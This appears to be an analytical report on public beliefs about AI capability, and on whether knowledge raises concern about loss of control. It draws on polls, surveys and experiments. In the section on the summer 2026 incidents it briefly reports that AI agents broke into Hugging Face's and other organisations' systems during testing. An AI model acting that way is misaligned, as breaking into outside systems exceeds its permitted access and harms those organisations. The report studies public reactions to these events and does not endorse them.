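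Pollsters could settle more of this at little cost by naming a type of task and asking for a success rate. For example, they could ask, "Out of 100 software jobs that each take a skilled person three hours, how many would the best AI system complete correctly?" For the kind of job that METR uses, the answer in May 2026 was about 80. Comparing people's answers with that figure would show whether they overestimate or underestimate AI on these tasks, and by how much.

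## Why beliefs about AI fall behind the systems

A person can form an accurate belief about AI and be wrong a year later without having reasoned badly. In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, described "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He attributed it to people's experience of old and free versions, and to AI having improved most in technical work. Others have suggested that people never knew what was hard for computers, that they notice errors more than successes, that some want AI to be weak, or that AI reminds them of films. There are decent figures on which systems people use, but the evidence for most of the other causes is anecdotal.

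### Old impressions and free versions

Karpathy thinks many people tried the free version of ChatGPT in 2025, laughed at its quirks and hallucinations, and let it inform their views a little too much. He mentions viral videos in which ChatGPT's voice mode fumbled the question of whether to walk or drive to the car wash (the right answer is to drive, since the car is what needs washing). Meanwhile, OpenAI's best paid model could spend an hour restructuring all the code of a large program, or find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Karpathy says these failures and abilities exist at the same time, so people who have seen only one talk past those who have seen the other.

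The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Karpathy's post and added an example. When someone asked ChatGPT's voice mode for its knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, it answered April 2024. Voice mode ran on a GPT-4o-era model, much older and weaker than the models behind OpenAI's best products. Willison says it feels as though the AI you can talk to should be the smartest one. Someone who chose voice mode to see how far AI had come, because it seemed the most human version, would have been testing a model with two-year-old knowledge.

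OpenAI replaced that model on 8 July 2026. Willison (2026) had mostly stopped using the old voice mode because it was weak, and found the new one very impressive. It can pass a difficult question to a frontier model and keep talking while it waits. But free users got a scaled-down version, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches GPT-Live voice model series ahead of broad GPT-5.6 release* (2026). Since 9 September, the choice of model for harder spoken questions has depended on the customer's plan (OpenAI, *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, 2026). Anyone who still cites the car-wash videos is describing a model that ChatGPT no longer uses for voice.

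Text chat has similar tiers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page from autumn 2026, says that free users get GPT-5.6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model of the previous generation, even when they press "Think" for a harder question. Subscribers to Plus, a mid-priced plan, get GPT-6 Sol in chat. They can use the stronger GPT-6 Astra in ChatGPT Work and Codex, OpenAI's agent products, but to choose it in text chat they need a plan such as Pro, which starts at $100 a month. Many paying customers who only chat will therefore not use OpenAI's best model. Free users can try Codex with a mid-range model, so they could see an agent at work.

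Most ChatGPT users have the free version. In February 2026, ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million subscribers, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge*, so between 5% and 6% of users paid. The press report *OpenAI projects 220 million paying ChatGPT users by 2030* says the company expects 8.5% of users to pay in 2030.

Agents are rarer still but spreading fast. Codex had 5 million weekly users at the start of June, mostly developers, according to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026). In July, NDTV's *OpenAI's Agents Reach 10 Million Users After ChatGPT Work Debut* put Codex and ChatGPT Work together at 10 million. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) reports that the two had more than 35 million weekly users by the end of September. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2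 billion weekly users across all OpenAI products, so about 3% of them used an agent. At least 25 million of those agent users were not among the 10 million in July. If using an agent changes what people think AI can do, polls from the first half of 2026 may already be out of date.

These are worldwide figures, whereas the polls of beliefs mostly cover Americans. Almost 90% of ChatGPT's users live outside the United States and Canada, according to The Decoder's *Only 5 percent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users pay*. Americans are probably more likely than average to pay, and some people use agents from other companies, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. The American share could therefore be well above 3%, but it would have to be many times higher for most Americans to have seen an agent work.

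People who pay for better AI models don't always use them. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted figures from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on the use of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer and were the best models for hard problems. The share of users who used them each day had just risen from under 1% to 7% on ChatGPT's free plan, and from 7% to 24% on the paid Plus plan. Willison took the low earlier figures as a sign that few people had ever used ChatGPT's menu to switch away from GPT-4o.

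The rise probably came from GPT-5's router, which chose a model for each question automatically. OpenAI later removed the router for free users and those on the $5 plan, and gave them its fastest and cheapest model by default, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*. Reasoning models can take several minutes to answer, and most users don't want to wait. Many people therefore see weaker AI partly because they prefer speed, which is reasonable if they want a recipe.

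### The arithmetic of delay

If an impression is m months old and the time horizon doubles every d months, the horizon has grown since then by a factor of

2^(m/d)

The two doubling times mentioned earlier give these results:

| Age of the impression | Growth if doubling every 4 months | Growth if doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
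| 18 months | 23-fold | 5.9-fold |
| 24 months | 64-fold | 11-fold |

Delays add up, so their growth factors multiply. Suppose someone last tried a chatbot a year ago, using a free model that was then six months behind the best one. Their picture of AI is 18 months old, and the horizon has since grown about 6-fold or 23-fold, depending on the doubling time. Willison's voice mode belongs roughly in the bottom row, if we measure its age from its knowledge cutoff.

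An eightfold longer horizon doesn't make AI eight times as useful, even on the tasks in the test. Suppose that b is 1 in the time horizon formula given earlier, and that the horizon was one hour when the person formed their impression and is eight hours now.

| Length of task for a skilled person | Success rate then | Success rate a year later |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 91% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 89% |
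| 10 hours | 9% | 44% |

People who use AI every week could still miss most of the year's progress if they stick to tasks it could already do. Someone who only gives the model six-minute tasks will hardly notice the improvement, because the model already succeeded at most of them. Its success rate on ten-hour tasks improved much more in relative terms, but someone who had seen it fail at ten out of eleven of them had good reason to stop trying.

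Growth on test tasks also differs from growth in everyday usefulness. METR measures work that someone can score, most of it software, and Naam's comparison with company data found far shorter horizons in real use. Other uses, such as advice about a family relationship, have no obvious time horizon. The table therefore shows the size of the delay for only one kind of work. A person whose view of AI is a year old may be badly wrong about that work but nearly right about everything else.

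### Progress in work that few people see

Karpathy's other cause is that recent gains are "peaky", with the peaks in highly technical areas such as programming, mathematics and research. Search, writing and advice have improved less, and this would be true even if everyone paid $200 a month for the best models. Computers can check results in the technical areas, for example by running a program's tests, whereas judging whether an essay is good is much harder. The companies also put most of their effort into programming because business customers pay for it.

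*What ChatGPT Users Want* summarizes an analysis of ChatGPT messages up to mid-2025, in which writing and guidance were the most popular uses, followed closely by seeking information. Over that period, people also shifted from work towards personal tasks, so the typical user was moving away from the areas where AI was improving fastest.

Programmers have the opposite experience. Karpathy was replying to a joke that people's awe of AI is perfectly correlated with how much they use it to code. He says that people who use the best agents for technical work suffer most from "AI Psychosis", because they can watch a model finish in one session work they would expect to take days or weeks. His account explains both groups without assuming that either is stupid, but it is one expert's impression, based largely on his own social media feed.

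The order in which AI gained its abilities may also affect what people believe about it. One forum writer, in a post on the origins of capability denial, imagines a world in which AI mastered burger-flipping and driving long before it could write software. Anyone could have seen those machines at work, so their abilities would have been hard to deny. But some of AI's best-known achievements were in board games and predicting the shapes of proteins, and people need some background to see why either was hard.

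### No baseline for comparison

People are surprised by what a computer does only if they know what computers couldn't do before. Programmers learn early that computers can easily factor a 20-digit number but, until fairly recently, struggled to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph. They also learn that computers lack common sense and don't understand informal language. Someone who has learned this will find a chatbot astonishing.

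Most people never had to learn it, because engineers spent decades hiding these weaknesses. Search engines gave useful results for badly worded questions, and Apple's assistant Siri answered in a human voice. A commenter on the post about capability denial suggests that ChatGPT only brought computers closer to what ordinary people already thought computers could do. These people ask whether ChatGPT isn't "just Siri but better". The commenter thinks Sora, which makes videos, impressed them far more than o3, one of the best reasoning models of its time.

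The Searchlight survey fits this explanation fairly well. In it, 45% of respondents thought a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, which would make a correct answer in good English unimpressive. But a missing baseline can't be the whole cause. Some of the strongest doubters are highly educated, including academics who know a lot about computers, and one commenter knew a professor who was sure that progress was about to stop.

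### Visible errors and invisible successes

A forum post on "two-peaked" beliefs about AI describes how a typical person might try ChatGPT for the first time. They have heard big claims about it, so they test it with harder and harder questions on a subject they know. It does well until it gets a detail wrong, and then they decide it is a toy and stop using it. This is more likely because chatbots answer confidently when a question is unclear, and because advertisements don't mention that good results take some skill.

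People who use AI for work are more forgiving of its mistakes. They learn to spot them, and they judge AI by its error rate, as they would a colleague. They also learn to ask better questions, so they get better answers. The post predicts that their opinion of AI will rise over time while the other group's falls, until most people have either a high or a low opinion of it and few are in between.

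YouGov's August 2025 question about software provides rough evidence that the public as a whole had not split into two camps. Similar shares rated AI better and worse than professionals, but the most common answer was "about equal", with at most a small second peak among people who thought AI much worse. Frequent users may still differ sharply from people who gave up on AI.

People also share AI's errors more than its successes. A video of a chatbot telling someone to walk to the car wash, without their car, is funny, but few people would share one in which it said to drive. When AI writes part of an app correctly, the app's users don't notice. So people who learn about AI from social media see some of its worst work, and some of its best in AI companies' advertisements, but can't tell from either how often it succeeds.

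A new release can narrow the gap when it reaches ordinary users. The forum post cites DeepSeek's R1, a free Chinese model from January 2025 that was the first reasoning model many people had tried. Karpathy passes on a similar suggestion that OpenClaw, an AI agent, caused a stir because many of its users had known AI only as a chatbot on a website. Nobody measured users' beliefs before and after either release, so both examples are impressions.

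Repeated surveys suggest that most people revise their views slowly. In YouGov's polls, ten-year expectations barely changed between 2023 and 2025, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that over nine months the public hardly raised its rating of AI's likely impact. Both questions were about the future, though, so a person could have been impressed by a new model without changing a forecast for 2040.

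### Reasons to want AI to be weak

One explanation is that people don't want to believe in AI's abilities. Big Think's *The rise of AI denialism* argues that society is in denial, the first stage of grief, because humans may soon lose "cognitive supremacy" to machines. This is hard to test because any doubt about AI can be called grief, even when the doubter has looked at the evidence and found it weak.

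Plain dislike is a simpler explanation, because it doesn't require people to deceive themselves about what AI can do. An essay in the magazine Persuasion cites the writer Jia Tolentino, who called AI "frankly gross" in *The New Yorker* and said she had never used ChatGPT. Someone who feels that way avoids AI, and so misses the experience that might have changed her mind.

The author of the forum post on the origins of capability denial thinks that many people assume anything they dislike must be bad in every way, so they go from "AI is harmful" to "AI doesn't work". In the author's account, companies then keep AI away from customers who would resent it, or use the cheapest model that will do, so the public sees little good AI and its low opinion seems justified. The best example in the post is that Reddit users dismissed apparently genuine footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated,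 doubting the robots while assuming that AI could make convincing video. The author admits that this is weak evidence and could find no polls on the subject.

Fear of losing work to AI could lead people to dismiss it or to learn more about it. An illustrator has a reason to insist that AI images are worthless, but also a reason to follow closely how good they are getting. Much of the American backlash against AI is about lost jobs, and people who expect to lose their jobs to AI can't think it useless. This fear may explain some of the disbelief among professionals, but it probably doesn't make the public as a whole underestimate AI.

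Distrust of hype needs no hidden motive at all. Suppose that a person thinks there is a 30% chance that the next model will be a large advance. Companies announce a large advance after 90% of real ones, but also after 60% of minor updates. When the announcement comes, the person should raise their estimate to

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 39%

These numbers are invented, but they show how someone can reason well and still hardly react to news that turns out to be true. The more often companies exaggerate, the less anyone should learn from their announcements. People who remember the self-driving trucks have some excuse for waiting until they see a result for themselves, but many of them won't see one, for the reasons Karpathy gives.

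### Science fiction

Films may lead people to think of capable AI as something in the future, even when they hear about current systems. Someone who thinks "real" AI means a robot that walks, talks and has feelings won't see a program that writes software as an early version of it. A report of AI agents breaking into a company's systems can also sound like a film plot, so people may treat it as another prediction. In the title of his July post, Willison called the attack on Hugging Face "science fiction that happened".

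There is little evidence that science fiction leads people to underestimate AI. In Pew's survey, far fewer people associated AI with robots or science fiction than with chatbots. Films also encourage people to overestimate AI, and may be why some think today's systems have emotions. Science fiction probably does more to make warnings about AI sound silly than to make people underestimate it.

### The skeptics' reading

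Skeptics can accept most of these facts and still argue that ordinary people are right to judge AI by what it does for them, and that enthusiasts rely on an unrepresentative sample. On this view, programmers see AI do well at work that a computer can check and assume it will soon do as well at nursing or running a business. METR's finding that judgment lags behind other abilities is a reason to doubt that assumption.

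Karpathy's account supports the skeptics. If AI has improved less at search, writing and advice than at programming, people who use it for those first three tasks may be right that it hasn't changed much. They would be wrong only if they claimed that AI in general has stalled. Programmers make the opposite error when they assume that AI has improved as much at other tasks as it has at programming. Experience with the free version is also relevant for someone deciding whether to use it.

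A volunteer for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, says the most common objection from students and strangers in the street is that AI won't be very powerful. These people may be right about the chatbots they have used, but that experience is little help in judging the risk from frontier systems. Losing control of AI would depend on abilities such as writing software and finding weaknesses in computer systems. These abilities have improved unusually fast, and most people have no reason to try them.

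## Whether better-informed people worry more

In surveys that the Pew Research Center ran between August and October 2024, 51% of 5,410 US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with only 15% of 1,013 AI experts (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). If more accurate beliefs about present AI raise concern about future risks, as step 3 of the argument claims, we would expect the experts to be more concerned than the public. But experts differ from the public in many ways besides what they know, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from knowledge.

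### What AI experts worry about

Pew found its experts by listing authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024. Some conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so "expert" here means anyone whose work relates to AI. Many may never have tried a frontier system before its release, and Pew did not test what they knew. There are no reliable figures on AI experts as a group, so Pew left their answers unweighted, and the percentages describe only the experts who replied.

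| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be good for the US over 20 years | 17% | 56% |
| Think AI is more likely to harm than benefit them | 43% | 15% |
| Highly concerned about job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Highly concerned about less human connection | 57% | 37% |
| Highly concerned about biased decisions | 55% | 55% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |

The experts were less worried than the public about jobs and human connection, just as worried about bias, and slightly more worried about inaccurate information. About half or more of each group was also highly concerned that people don't understand what AI can do. McClain and colleagues did not compare the two groups' worries about loss of control.

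The experts also rated AI's abilities more highly than the public did. Among the experts, 51% said today's AI would drive people around better than human drivers, compared with 19% of the public. For every task in the survey, at most 26% of the public thought AI would outperform the people who do it for a living. The group that rated AI as more capable was therefore also the more hopeful one, which counts against step 3.

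The public was far more pessimistic than the experts about jobs in general, but not about truck drivers' jobs. 62% of the experts expected AI to leave fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public. People who think AI can already drive well seem to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers as a result. Knowing about an ability may therefore make people expect the particular harm it could cause, even if they feel better about AI overall. The same could be true of loss of control, but people would have to learn about the abilities relevant to that risk, which don't include driving well.

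Selection could explain much of the difference between experts and the public. People who find AI exciting are more likely to make a career of it, and they would be excited even if the career taught them nothing. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned and 15% were more concerned than excited. Among the public, the figures were 11% and 51%. If learning about AI had no effect on anyone's feelings, then excited people would have to be

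(47/15) / (11/51) ≈ 14.5

times as likely as concerned people to become experts. That is a large factor, but very few people become AI researchers, and not many of those can have started out disliking the subject.

Gender explains much less of the gap between experts and the public. Among the experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. Those figures and the overall 56% imply that about three quarters of the experts were men. With equal numbers of men and women, the overall figure would be about 50%, still nearly three times the public's.

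Experts' views also seem to depend on where they work. Among the experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at companies. Company staff may have seen more of the newest systems, but they also have an incentive to defend their colleagues and protect their salaries.

### Self-rated knowledge and experience

In *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 Swedes in 2024 how much they knew about AI and what they expected it to lead to. They then used latent class analysis to sort respondents into three groups by their pattern of answers. Optimists (47%) expected medical breakthroughs and little harm. Ambivalents (42%) also expected breakthroughs, but most of them expected mass unemployment, damage to democracy and superintelligent machines beyond human control as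 well. Skeptics (11%) expected few effects, good or bad.

People who rated their knowledge of AI as good or very good had 2.78 times the odds of being optimists rather than skeptics. If there were three optimists for every skeptic among people who claim little knowledge, there would be about eight among those who claim more. Fors Connolly and colleagues therefore describe the optimists as having higher self-rated knowledge. But the odds of being an optimist rather than an ambivalent were only 1.25 times as high, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

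This result favors the four-step argument more than it first appears to. People who claimed to know about AI were more likely to expect it to matter, but not clearly more likely to be hopeful than worried. Skeptics who learned enough to change their minds might join either of the other groups, and roughly four in five of the people who expected uncontrollable superintelligence were ambivalents. However, self-rated knowledge may mostly reflect confidence. In the Bryson Gillette survey described earlier, people's ratings of their own understanding poorly predicted their scores.

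The Swedish answers also don't follow the order that the argument assumes. More people expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (34%) than expected AI to do every type of job as well as humans (28%). So at least 1 in 20 Swedes expected the first but not the second. Perhaps they were thinking of jobs like plumbing and nursing when they answered the question about work, or of films when they answered the one about superintelligence.

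Experience of using AI is another stand-in for knowledge. In May 2024, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*) asked 1,330 US adults to rate from 1 to 7 how worried they were about eight possible outcomes of AI, including faked election material, losing one's job and robots that become conscious. People with more experience of tools like ChatGPT scored 0.26 points lower, after controlling for income, education, gender, party, religiosity and attitudes to science and innovation. This difference was similar in size to the gender gap, with women scoring 0.27 points higher than men. People with more experience were also more supportive of developing AI, by 0.86 points on another seven-point scale.

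It's unclear whether using ChatGPT makes people less worried or whether less worried people are more likely to use it. Palm and colleagues also review earlier studies, most of which found that people with more knowledge or experience of AI were more positive about it. In one study, however, Americans who were familiar with AI were more willing to support self-driving cars and autonomous surgery, but not autonomous weapons. People's attitudes may depend as much on what they learn about AI as on how much they learn.

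### Tested knowledge

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested people's knowledge of AI instead of asking them to rate it themselves. People who scored lower tended to be more receptive to AI, meaning more willing to use it. Of 301 online participants who made a prediction, 64% expected willingness to rise with knowledge. All 36 executives of a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at the customers who knew more about AI.

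For most of the tasks in the studies, people who knew less about AI were more willing to use it. In a sample of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, those who scored lower on a 25-question test of AI knowledge were more willing to let AI do jobs such as writing a funny story or training new employees. Tully and colleagues think this is because people who know less about AI find it magical, and so feel awe when it does something that seems to need a human mind, while people who understand how it works are less impressed. For tasks that didn't seem to need distinctly human qualities, people with higher scores were more willing to use AI.

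In another study in the same paper, with 1,000 online participants, those who did better on a 17-question test thought AI was more capable and feared it less. This result matters most for step 3. The study measured fear with four statements, including that AI will turn against humans and that it will make them obsolete. Participants also rated whether AI could do seven tasks, from recommending music to piloting a plane.

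The effects were small. On seven-point scales, each extra correct answer was associated with 0.07 points more perceived capability and 0.09 points less fear, so someone with 15 correct answers would on average be only about half a point less fearful than someone with 10. The reported statistics imply a correlation of about −0.11 between test scores and fear, so differences in AI literacy account for roughly 1% of the variation in fear. Still, the study tested knowledge, and its questions covered something close to loss of control. People who knew more were slightly less afraid, which counts against the argument that better-informed people worry more.

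The paper found that people with lower scores were more willing to use AI, even though they feared it more and thought it less capable. Its title could give the mistaken impression that ignorant people are relaxed about AI. The people most inclined to see AI as magical also rated its ability lower, although the American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025) warns that advertising AI as magic may lead customers to overestimate it, which is possible.

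Tully and colleagues also compared 27 countries, and these results fit the argument better. They measured each country's AI knowledge with an index of AI jobs, courses and programming activity, and compared it with how many people agreed with four positive statements, such as that AI has more benefits than drawbacks. Doubling a country's index score was associated with about 6 points less agreement, or a little under 4 after adjusting for the country's level of development. This is the opposite of the pattern within the United States, where Pew's experts were more positive than the public. The comparison between countries is weak evidence because rich and poor countries differ in many other ways, but the contrast shows how much the answer can depend on which groups are compared.

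### Knowing how AI works and knowing what it can do

A test of AI literacy mostly covers how AI works, where people encounter it and how to use it responsibly. Knowing these things is different from knowing what AI can do. Someone who knows that a language model predicts the next word may wrongly conclude that it can't do anything complicated. That person would probably still do better on the test than someone who has watched an agent write a working program but has no idea how it did so. Yet the person who watched the agent knows more of what the four-step argument requires people to know.

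Even when Tully and colleagues asked what AI can do, they measured opinions. A participant who said that AI could definitely pilot a plane got a higher capability score whether or not that was true. A proper test of step 3 would give people a quiz on current capabilities, such as Bryson Gillette's, along with a question about loss of control. It would then repeat both with the same people a year later to see whether those who had learned more had also become more worried.

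Income complicates these comparisons too. In Fox News' April 2026 poll, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*, 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favorable opinion of AI, compared with 43% of all voters. If richer people also know more about AI, knowledgeable people will seem more positive even if income is the whole reason. But this may not distort the other studies much. Palm and colleagues found that people with higher incomes were slightly more concerned after controlling for other factors, and AI literacy was almost unrelated to income in one of Tully and colleagues' samples.

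General knowledge is a bigger problem, because a test of AI literacy is partly a test of general knowledge. In that same sample, AI literacy had a correlation of 0.51 with scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. Interest in AI also matters, since people who enjoy AI read about it and try it, while people who dislike it often avoid it.

Comparisons by age point the other way. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025, in which 62% of people under 30 had heard a lot about AI, compared with 32% of those aged 65 and over. The younger group was also more likely to think that AI would make people worse at thinking creatively (61%, compared with about four in ten of the older group). A defender of the argument could cite this as evidence that better-informed people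 worry more, but the comparison is no more reliable than those that favor the critics, because someone starting a career has more to lose from AI than someone who has finished one.

### As Americans heard more about AI

Comparing the same country at different times avoids some of these problems, since the public of 2025 was mostly the same people as the public of 2022. Pew has asked two of its questions almost every year:

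| Year | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | not available | 37% | 18% |
| 2022 | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| 2023 | 33% | 52% | 10% |
| 2024 | 40% | 51% | 11% |
| 2025 | 47% | 50% | 10% |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, awareness of AI rose by 7 points and concern rose by 14, which fits the argument that awareness raises concern. Over the next two years, however, awareness rose by another 14 points and concern fell by 2. This suggests that hearing about AI is not enough to make people worry.

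This evidence has limits. People can hear a lot about AI without learning what it can do, and much of what they heard was probably advertising. Pew's question also measures concern relative to excitement, so anyone whose concern and excitement both grew would give the same answer as before. Most of the people whom news about AI could easily alarm may also have become concerned already, during the 2023 jump.

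In any case the calm didn't last, at least on another pollster's question. In the Quinnipiac University poll, the share who thought AI would do more harm than good rose from 44% in 2025 to 55% in March 2026, while more people were using it. This looks inconsistent with Palm and colleagues' finding that people with experience of AI are less concerned, but the two can both be true. In an example with invented numbers, 40% of people use AI in the first year. Of the users, 30% expect more harm than good, as do 55% of everyone else, which makes 45% overall. A year later 60% use it, and the shares have risen to 45% of users and 70% of non-users. The overall figure is now

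0.60 × 45% + 0.40 × 70% = 55%

Users are 25 points less pessimistic than non-users in both years, yet the country as a whole becomes 10 points more pessimistic. Using AI might even make people slightly less worried while something else increases everyone's worry by more. The American backlash over jobs, power bills and data centers is an obvious candidate.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and AI agents also entered the systems of other outside organizations. These events were close to an ideal experiment for the four-step argument, because the news was about something AI had already done, was obviously connected to loss of control, and did not depend on a forecast. If evidence of present capabilities raises concern, polls taken after that summer should show more concern than polls taken before it.

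The polls before and after the incidents mostly asked different questions. CBS News and YouGov surveyed about 2,000 adults in mid-May and again in mid-September. CBS News' *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that in May most people expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and two thirds doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that people still tended to expect fewer jobs in September. The jobs question was the most clearly repeated one, but it had the least to do with the incidents.

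The September poll did ask about loss of control, or something near it. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others. The May article has no such question to compare this with. If CBS had asked it both times, polls of this size could have detected a change of about 4 points, since their margins of error were 2.7 and 2.5 points and the margin for the difference between them is

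√(2.7² + 2.5²) ≈ 3.7

General opinion of AI seems to have changed little. In the April Fox News poll, 54% of registered voters had an unfavorable opinion of AI. In an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos, 57% of adults said AI was bad for society, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The questions and samples differ, so the actual change could be larger or smaller than 3 points, but these figures don't suggest that the public was shocked.

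The incidents may have affected *what* people fear. In the October poll, 73% said there was a high risk of AI breaking into secure computer systems, the highest figure for any risk listed. Job losses came second at 65%. This ranking is consistent with a summer of news about break-ins by AI agents, but people feared hackers long before that, and there is no earlier figure for the same question.

Even a large increase in worry would have been hard to interpret by October. Leaders of AI companies had publicly called for a slowdown, President Trump had called the warnings a hoax, and data centers had become an issue in the midterm elections. People who became more worried in those months could have been responding to the agents, the executives' statements or the cost of electricity.

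### Concern without knowledge

By autumn 2026 most Americans were uneasy about AI, whatever pollsters asked. In September the Associated Press and the polling center NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, according to Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*. Yet the surveys of beliefs described earlier suggest that many Americans know little about what AI can do, so people can evidently worry about AI without knowing much about it.

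The AP's interviewees included Ron Theusch, a truck driver from rural Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 around the clock. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, which he said people relate to. Most of Pew's experts would share his worry about trucks. An accurate account of present AI might strengthen or weaken his other worry, which came from a film.

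This is a difficulty for the argument, because people who are already concerned can't be added to the number who are. The worked example at the start of the report, with 40% of people underestimating AI and 30% overestimating it, ignored how many were concerned to begin with. Suppose now that concern is simply yes or no, and that a share C of each group already has it. Only the unconcerned can become concerned, and only the concerned can stop, so the net gain is

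c × r × [u × (1 − C) − o × C]

With the same invented rates, it comes out like this:

| Already concerned (C) | Gain from underestimators | Loss from overestimators | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 3.4 points | 1.2 points | +2.1 points |
| 57% | 2.2 points | 2.1 points | 0.0 points |
| 80% | 1.0 point | 3.0 points | −2.0 points |

The more people already worry, the less a campaign of accurate information can increase their number, and once their share passes u/(u + o), or 57% with these numbers, the campaign reduces it. By coincidence, 57% is also the share of Americans who called AI bad for society in October. The model leaves out people who are already worried and become more so, which might matter more than the number of worried people. But it suggests that a campaigner who wants to raise concern should choose a risk that few people take seriously yet.

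### The defenders' reply

Defenders of the argument can say that their claim was about how seriously people take loss of control compared with everything else, not about worry in general. On this view, ignorance does little to stop people worrying, but it leads them to worry about the wrong things. A person who thinks of AI as a chatbot will naturally fear lazy students and lost office jobs, because a chatbot might cause those.

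The October poll gives this some support. These are the shares who saw a high risk of each outcome:

| Risk from the growth of AI | Say the risk is high |
|---|---|
| Hacking of secure computer systems | 73% |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% |
| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| More economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

Concern about extinction is the least common, by a wide margin. In Pew's 2025 survey, people who thought AI's risks to society were high most often said this was because AI would weaken human skills and connections. In Sweden in 2024, 66% of respondents thought AI would never lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control. Concern about extinction, at 33%, is also at the level where, in the model above, accurate information would raise it most.

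People can rank extinction last without being ignorant. Extinction is surely less likely than hacking, which has already happened. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could reasonably decline to call that high, but might still think extinction is the most important problem in the world. The phrase "high risk" doesn't separate how likely something is from how bad it would be, and the defenders' case depends on that distinction.

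Other polls suggest that the public is already worried about control. About 8 in 10 adults told the AP and NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and most people in CBS's September poll worried that AI would harm people on its own. The AP result may mean less than it appears to, because "human control" could refer to preventing a takeover by machines or to having a person check a computer's decision to refuse someone a loan. The CBS result is harder to dismiss. If most people worry about AI acting on its own, loss of control is less neglected than defenders think.

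People may still give controlling AI a low priority. The AP and NORC asked how important it was for the government to pursue various goals with AI, and people could call any number of them important. About as many said this of protecting workers as of keeping AI under control, and most also said it of growing the economy and limiting harm to the environment. This shows that people care about control when someone raises it, but a pollster would have to make them choose to learn whether they would put it ahead of the price of groceries.

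Politics may also be starting to shape which risks people take seriously. In October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, and 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk of inequality. But majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated the risk of hacking as high. Kahan and colleagues found that better-informed people were more divided on climate change, and the same could happen with extinction if the parties keep diverging.

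Hacking is also the capability that the summer's incidents demonstrated, so views on it show how much believing in one danger leads people to believe in another. Since 73% of Americans saw a high risk of hacking and 33% saw a high risk of extinction, at least 40% must have seen a high risk of hacking but not of extinction. These people already accept that AI is dangerously good at breaking into computers, so more evidence of its hacking won't change their views much. They lack a reason to think that a system which can break into a company might one day be impossible to stop.

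## Experiments that tell people about AI's progress and risks

An *information experiment* tests whether learning about AI changes people's concern. Researchers give information to randomly chosen participants and compare their later answers with those of participants who didn't get it. If enough people take part, the two groups will be much alike in income, age and interest in computers, so a large difference in their answers probably comes from the information. Simply comparing people who know a lot about AI with people who know little can't show this effect, because those groups differed before they learned anything.

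Step 3, the central claim of the argument, appears never to have been tested directly. A direct test would have to change what people believe AI can do now and then measure their concern about future risks, and no known experiment does both. Participants in the existing experiments are told when AI might take their jobs, see headlines about extinction, or do a few tasks with a chatbot.

### Forecasts of lost jobs

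In March 2024, political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether people worry more about AI when they hear that it will arrive sooner. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups, according to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). Three groups read a forecast of job losses from "transformative AI", each with a different arrival date (2026, 2030 or 2060). The fourth read no forecast.

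UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which each forecast came from unnamed experts, who thought machine learning and robotics could replace workers from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, rated their worry about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

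The forecast date made little difference. People who read about 2026 were generally no more worried about job losses than people who read about 2060, and no more in favor of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. The three forecasts taken together modestly raised worry about unemployment but didn't change support for the policies. At most, readers came to expect automation a little sooner.

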